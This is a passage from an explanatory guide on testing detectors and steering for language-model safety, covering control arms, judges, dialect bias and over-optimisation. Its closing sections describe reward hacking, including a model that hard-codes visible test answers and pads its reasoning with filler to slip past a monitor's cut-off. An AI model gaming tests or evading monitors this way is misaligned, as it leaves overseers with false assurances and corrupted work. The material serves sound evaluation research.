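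This mask would have scored perfectly on a count of exact copies. Ippolito and colleagues instead used BLEU, which rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, and counted a score above 0.75 as a copy. By that measure, models without a mask copied up to twice as often as a count of exact copies suggests. The researchers note that the 0.75 threshold is only an approximation, because a human reader might not regard every output that scores above it as a copy.

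### Choosing an independent judge

The judge can be a group of people or another model. It should share neither training data nor labels with the detector, and it should not be told which version of the system wrote each response. Neither the tests of CARE nor those of value-filtered decoding met both conditions.

A judge that was accurate before the intervention may be much less accurate afterwards. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in three ways. They removed toxic documents from its training data, steered it with PPLM, and filtered its output by generating up to four continuations and keeping the first that a classifier rated as safe. They measured the results with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier separate from the one in the filter. With the output filter alone, the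 share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 5%. Adding the strictest filtering of the training data lowered the share to 1%.

Human raters agreed with the classifier that toxicity had fallen, and they ranked the methods in much the same order. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that the classifier scored above 0.75 were false positives, according to the raters. A likely reason is that the interventions had removed much of the toxic text but left many of the classifier's mistakes. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could therefore mean removing harmless mentions of gay people.

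The human ratings have limits too. Raters agreed moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and each setting had only 300 rated continuations. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which researchers still use. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, uses it to test when to steer a model. A newer classifier may make fewer mistakes than the one Welbl and colleagues used, but a developer can find out only by having people rate responses from every version of the system, including the best one.

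### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company adds a detector to its customer-service model. After each alarm, the software rolls back 20 tokens and steers the rest of the response. The company generates 1,000 responses without the intervention and 1,000 with it. The detector then scores all the finished responses, and independent judges check them for insults.

| | Without the intervention | With the intervention | Difference |
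|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Judged insulting | 10% | 6% | 4 points |

The uncertainty in the judges' result comes from the standard error of the difference between two shares:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) = 0.0121

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 2.4 points either way, so the true reduction probably lies between 1.6 and 6.4 points. The intervention very likely reduced insults, but the company can't tell whether it prevented about one in six or well over half. The interval covers only chance variation between samples, not errors such as judges overlooking a certain kind of insult.

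The 18-point fall in the flag rate shows that the intervention changed what the detector reacts to. Reporting it as a 90% reduction in insults would be wrong, because insulting responses fell by only 40%, from 100 to 60. Without the intervention, the detector flagged 200 responses, so at least 100 flags were false alarms. With it, the detector flagged 20, so it missed at least 40 insulting responses. If the company monitored its live service with the same detector, it would see a rate of 2% when the real rate was about 6%.

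Using the same 1,000 prompts in both conditions can make the result more precise. Suppose that with the intervention, 55 replies changed from insulting to acceptable and 15 changed from acceptable to insulting. The difference is still 4 points, but the interval shrinks to about 1.6 points either way. Comparing the replies prompt by prompt also shows the 15 new insults, which you can't see from the two percentages alone.

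### Comparing four versions of the system

Comparing responses with and without the intervention can't show whether the detector mattered, because a rollback lets the model try again whatever triggered it, and steering may help at any point in a response. A fuller test has four arms: no intervention, intervention after an alarm, equally frequent intervention at random points, and constant intervention. The next table extends the invented example to these arms, with 1,000 responses in each. In the constant arm, the software steers every token.

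| Arm | Responses affected | Insulting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| After an alarm | 20% | 6% | 78% |
| At random points | 20% | 9% | 77% |
| Constant | 100% | 5% | 65% |

The comparison with the random arm shows how much the alarms contribute. The difference is 3 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points either way, so the detector probably contributed most of the improvement. If the random arm had also reached 6%, the alarms would have shown no benefit over random triggering. Constant steering produces slightly fewer insults, but the one-point difference could easily be chance, and it lowers usefulness by 13 points.

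The random interventions should come as early in the response as the real ones. A simple way to do this is to record where the alarms occurred and intervene at the same positions in other responses chosen at random. Timing matters because early changes are more likely to alter the rest of the text. Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) found this in *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* by changing tokens at various positions in a model's solutions to mathematics problems.

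Their main experiment compared a detector with a fixed schedule. A small model writes a solution, and at certain points a stronger model adds a short passage. The schedule fixes these points in advance, while the detector chooses them by predicting, from the small model's confidence so far, whether the solution will fail. The table shows results on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The last two columns give the average number of tokens the stronger model wrote per problem.

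| Small model | Correct alone | Best fixed schedule | Detector | Tokens: fixed schedule | Tokens: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 86.5% | 91.8% | about 126 | 141 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 75.0% | 88.8% | about 111 | 195 |

The schedule alone accounts for most of the gain over the small model. The detector-guided version scored a few points higher, but it also received more help, especially with Llama, so not all of that difference comes from better timing. When Trivedi and colleagues compared the detector and the schedule with equal amounts of help, the detector did better in 16 of 21 settings for Qwen and 13 of 21 for Llama. Each result comes from one run on 200 problems, and the table's detector results use whichever threshold did best on those same problems.

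They also claim that fixed insertions of 32 tokens lowered Llama's average accuracy to 30.9%. In their results, 30.9 is the number of tokens used, and the accuracy is 55.4%, higher than the model's accuracy without help.

Two other experiments match the arms more closely. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) replaces some of a base model's tokens with those of a reasoning model, at points where the two disagree and the base model is uncertain. Replacing equally many tokens at random positions consistently worked less well. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) tests which token to choose rather than when to intervene. It compares three ways of choosing the next token at points of high uncertainty: using a probe, picking at random from the same candidates, and taking the most probable one. When the model had several attempts at each problem, the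 probe beat both alternatives with budgets of 32 and 64 interventions. For budgets of 8 and 16, the paper claims an advantage only over ordinary sampling.

For steering, *Right Token, Right Time* uses the same direction, layer and strength in every arm, so that only the timing differs.

### A detector that worked for another reason

Control arms can also show that an intervention worked for a different reason than its designers expected. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested language models that use software tools. Its detector checks tool results for impossible values, such as a negative price. When it finds one, it adds a note to the result that names the problem and lists other tools the model could try. This intervention adds text between steps instead of changing token probabilities, but the question of what caused the improvement is the same.

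On tasks with deliberately corrupted tool results, the notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Panthi and Abdelfattah then varied one part of the note at a time. Without the list of tools, the note had no measurable benefit, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. A generic warning did about as well as a precise diagnosis, and delaying the warning made no measurable difference.

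Timing may still matter. Each comparison used 114 pairs of runs, which can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so the test would probably have missed a timing effect of 10 points. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating, before the test, how many responses are needed to detect the smallest difference that would affect the decision.

The constant arm attached a warning to every result, about 600 per model, compared with 80 to 91 from the detector. The two arms completed a similar number of tasks. But each constant warning also listed alternative tools, so the constant arm gave the model more help as well as more warnings, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the help from those of the warnings.

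### Measuring side effects

A model can avoid insulting anyone by refusing every request, so the test should count refusals separately, and judges should rate usefulness on ordinary requests as well as risky ones. Output constraints can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the prompts should include requests that the model ought to refuse.

An average effect of zero can hide harm on some tasks. When no tool results were corrupted, Panthi and Abdelfattah's models completed 74 of 114 tasks with the detector and 74 without it, but five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it. Trivedi and colleagues report such changes as a rescue rate, for wrong answers corrected, and a break rate, for right answers spoiled. For Qwen, the detector's version had a rescue rate of 18.2% and a break rate of 1.0%. They define the rescue rate as a share of the small model's wrong answers, but the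 accuracy figures add up only if it is a share of all problems.

Evaluators need more than one measure of fluency. In the tests by Welbl and colleagues, human raters saw little difference in grammar, clarity or consistency between the original model and the less toxic versions. Yet the model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted ordinary text about as poorly as a model with less than a third of its parameters. Raters who read only short samples may miss such a loss. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can look normal when a model writes fluent text that ignores the question.

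Measuring diversity requires several responses to the same prompt. In the customer example from the section on reweighting, one detector error led a filter to make every reply begin with "Thanks". Each reply might be fine alone, so a judge who saw only one per prompt would not notice the repetition. The developer can count how many replies differ in meaning in each arm and compare the counts. The sampling settings must be the same across arms, because a lower temperature also reduces variety.

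The cost of an intervention should include generating any discarded text and running the detector. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their notes with a second language model that reviewed each tool call in advance. The notes raised task completion by 15 points and the cost by 7%. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points, which could be due to chance, and the cost by 498%. Their version of the reviewer used different models from the original, so a better-tuned one might raise completion further.

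### Results for different groups of users

Averages can hide serious harm to a minority of users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used harmless text to test four ways of detoxifying GPT-2: PPLM, GeDi, output filtering and fine-tuning. They compared tweets in African-American English with versions of the same tweets in the English more typical of white Americans, and also collected tweets that mention minority groups with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

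All the methods tested raised perplexity most on African-American English and on tweets that mention minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with minority mentions. Stronger guidance widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without any intervention, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest tested setting.

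That setting is extreme, but raters also noticed the effect in generated text. They compared each method's continuations with the original model's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. After prompts in African-American English, every method was more likely than the original model to change the subject. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of these groups as signs of toxicity.

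An automatic judge can also show a difference between groups where people see none. After Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data, Perspective API flagged toxic continuations for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found similarly low toxicity for both, but they rated only 100 samples per dialect.

Perplexity is a poor way to detect such bias in an output filter. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) / n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. If a filter rejects 99% of texts about women, the limit for a 100-token text is ln(100) / 100, or 0.046, so perplexity on those texts rises by less than 5%. Counting how often the system rejects or rewrites text from each group reveals the problem directly.

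Small groups also need larger samples than a representative test would include. If 5% of users write in a certain dialect, a test with 1,000 responses per arm includes about 50 responses to them in each arm. A fall in usefulness from 60% to 40% among those users would lower the overall average by one point. The confidence interval for the change within the group would extend about 19 points either way, nearly as large as the effect. Collecting several hundred prompts from each group solves this, and the developer can weight each group by its real share of users when calculating the overall result.

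More recent statistical guarantees, such as the one for value-filtered decoding, hold only on average, so this kind of breakdown is still necessary.

### Prompts unlike the training data

A detector usually does best on the kinds of faults its developers had in mind. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector caught 79.6% of the hidden faults in one benchmark. They then had someone design new faults from a published classification of real failures, without seeing the kinds of rules the detector used. The detector caught only about 46% of these. It found 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 within plausible text.

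The new faults also exposed a weakness in the outcome measure. The notes did not change how many tasks the models completed, partly because about two thirds of the tasks succeeded despite the fault. But in about one in five traceable cases, the corrupted value spread to later steps, and most of those tasks still counted as successes. A test of a writing system can have the same problem if judges check only whether the response answers the question, without comparing its figures with the source.

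To test on unfamiliar prompts, the developer can hold back a whole topic, language or type of request from training, or ask someone who has not worked on the detector to write new prompts. A random sample of the original dataset is not enough, because it contains the same topics and labelling mistakes.

### When stronger guidance makes responses worse

Strengthening an intervention selects more heavily for responses with good detector scores. Some of these responses score well because the detector misjudges them, and their share grows as the intervention gets stronger, an effect called over-optimisation.

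In a hypothetical example, a detector rates the quality of responses, and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scores up to 0.95 equal the true quality. Responses that score above 0.95 merely imitate features the detector scores highly, and their true quality is 0. The software generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Chance that its true quality is 0 | Average true quality |
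|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |

The chance in the third column is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n drafts. The average score rises as the number of drafts increases. Choosing among four drafts improves the responses, but choosing among 50 makes them far worse than no selection.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in real responses. In a partly artificial test, they took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the scores misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, a more cautious selection rule gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring draft.

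They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true measure of quality. In some runs, the small model's score kept rising with the number of drafts while the larger model's score rose and then fell. People did not judge these responses, so the test shows that the two models' scores diverged but is only indirect evidence that quality fell.

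The cautious rule applies the exponential rule to whole drafts, picking each with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Khalaf and colleagues show that true quality peaks at the value of λ where score and quality stop being positively correlated among the selected drafts. To find that value, the developer needs a set of drafts with both detector scores and independent ratings, but has to collect it only once for a given model and detector.

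Khalaf and colleagues prove that when a system chooses the best of n drafts, true quality can rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that a detector that rates every response too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response remains safe. The same error would disrupt a threshold filter, which depends on the actual value of the score.

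The paper also describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) on optimising a prompt. One change to the prompt raised a measure of how well the model's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had only copied the expected wording, and its precision at finding defects did not improve.

These studies concern complete responses and prompts, so their exact curves may not apply to methods that reweight tokens. However, the growing dialect gap under GeDi shows that stronger token-level guidance can also amplify a classifier's errors. A developer should test several strengths and plot the independent judges' results for each. The final result should come from new prompts, because choosing the best of several settings favours one that scored well by chance on the prompts used to compare them.

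### Near-zero scores alongside the unwanted behaviour

Training a model against a detector creates even stronger pressure, because the model's weights can adapt. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems. The model could see one test per problem and was rewarded for passing it, so it could cheat by writing a program that returned the expected answer to that test and solved nothing else. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests to detect this cheating. In a run without a monitor, 98% of the final programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

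Zhou and Tao then added a penalty based on one of three monitors. The first was a probe. The other two cut off the model's reasoning partway and checked whether the model would already write its final program. Doing so early suggests cheating, because a cheating program is short and needs no reasoning. One of these two monitors checked at five points, and the other only after the first quarter of the reasoning. On recorded examples, all three monitors separated cheating from honest programs moderately well, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.78. The table shows the results of three training runs with each monitor.

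| Monitor | Monitor's score at the end | Programs that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | About 0.000000001 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Five cut-off points | Median of 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One cut-off point | Median of 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

With the two cut-off monitors, the median score was zero in all six runs, although the share of cheating programs ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seeds. The average score was not a reliable guide to cheating either, since with one cut-off point it was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

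In the cheating runs, the model had learned to begin with generic remarks. In one run, all 128 sampled responses opened with a sentence about carefully reading the tests. This filler delayed the cheating program until after the cut-off, so the monitor detected no early commitment. Delay was an easy way to avoid the penalty, which compared each response only with others to the same prompt, so none lost any reward if all of them committed late.

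The probe failed because the software read it at a different position during training than in validation. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the program, but the training software added a question about honesty and a fixed answer, then read the probe after them. At that position the score was almost zero from the first recorded step, so the probe had almost no effect on the model's training.

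Three runs per monitor, all in one environment, are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that the same near-zero score can accompany very different behaviour. A model's weights stay fixed during decoding, so it cannot learn to evade a detector then, but the detector can still fail in the same way as the probe. Before relying on a low alarm rate, a developer can insert known bad responses into the complete system and check that the score rises at the position where the software reads it.
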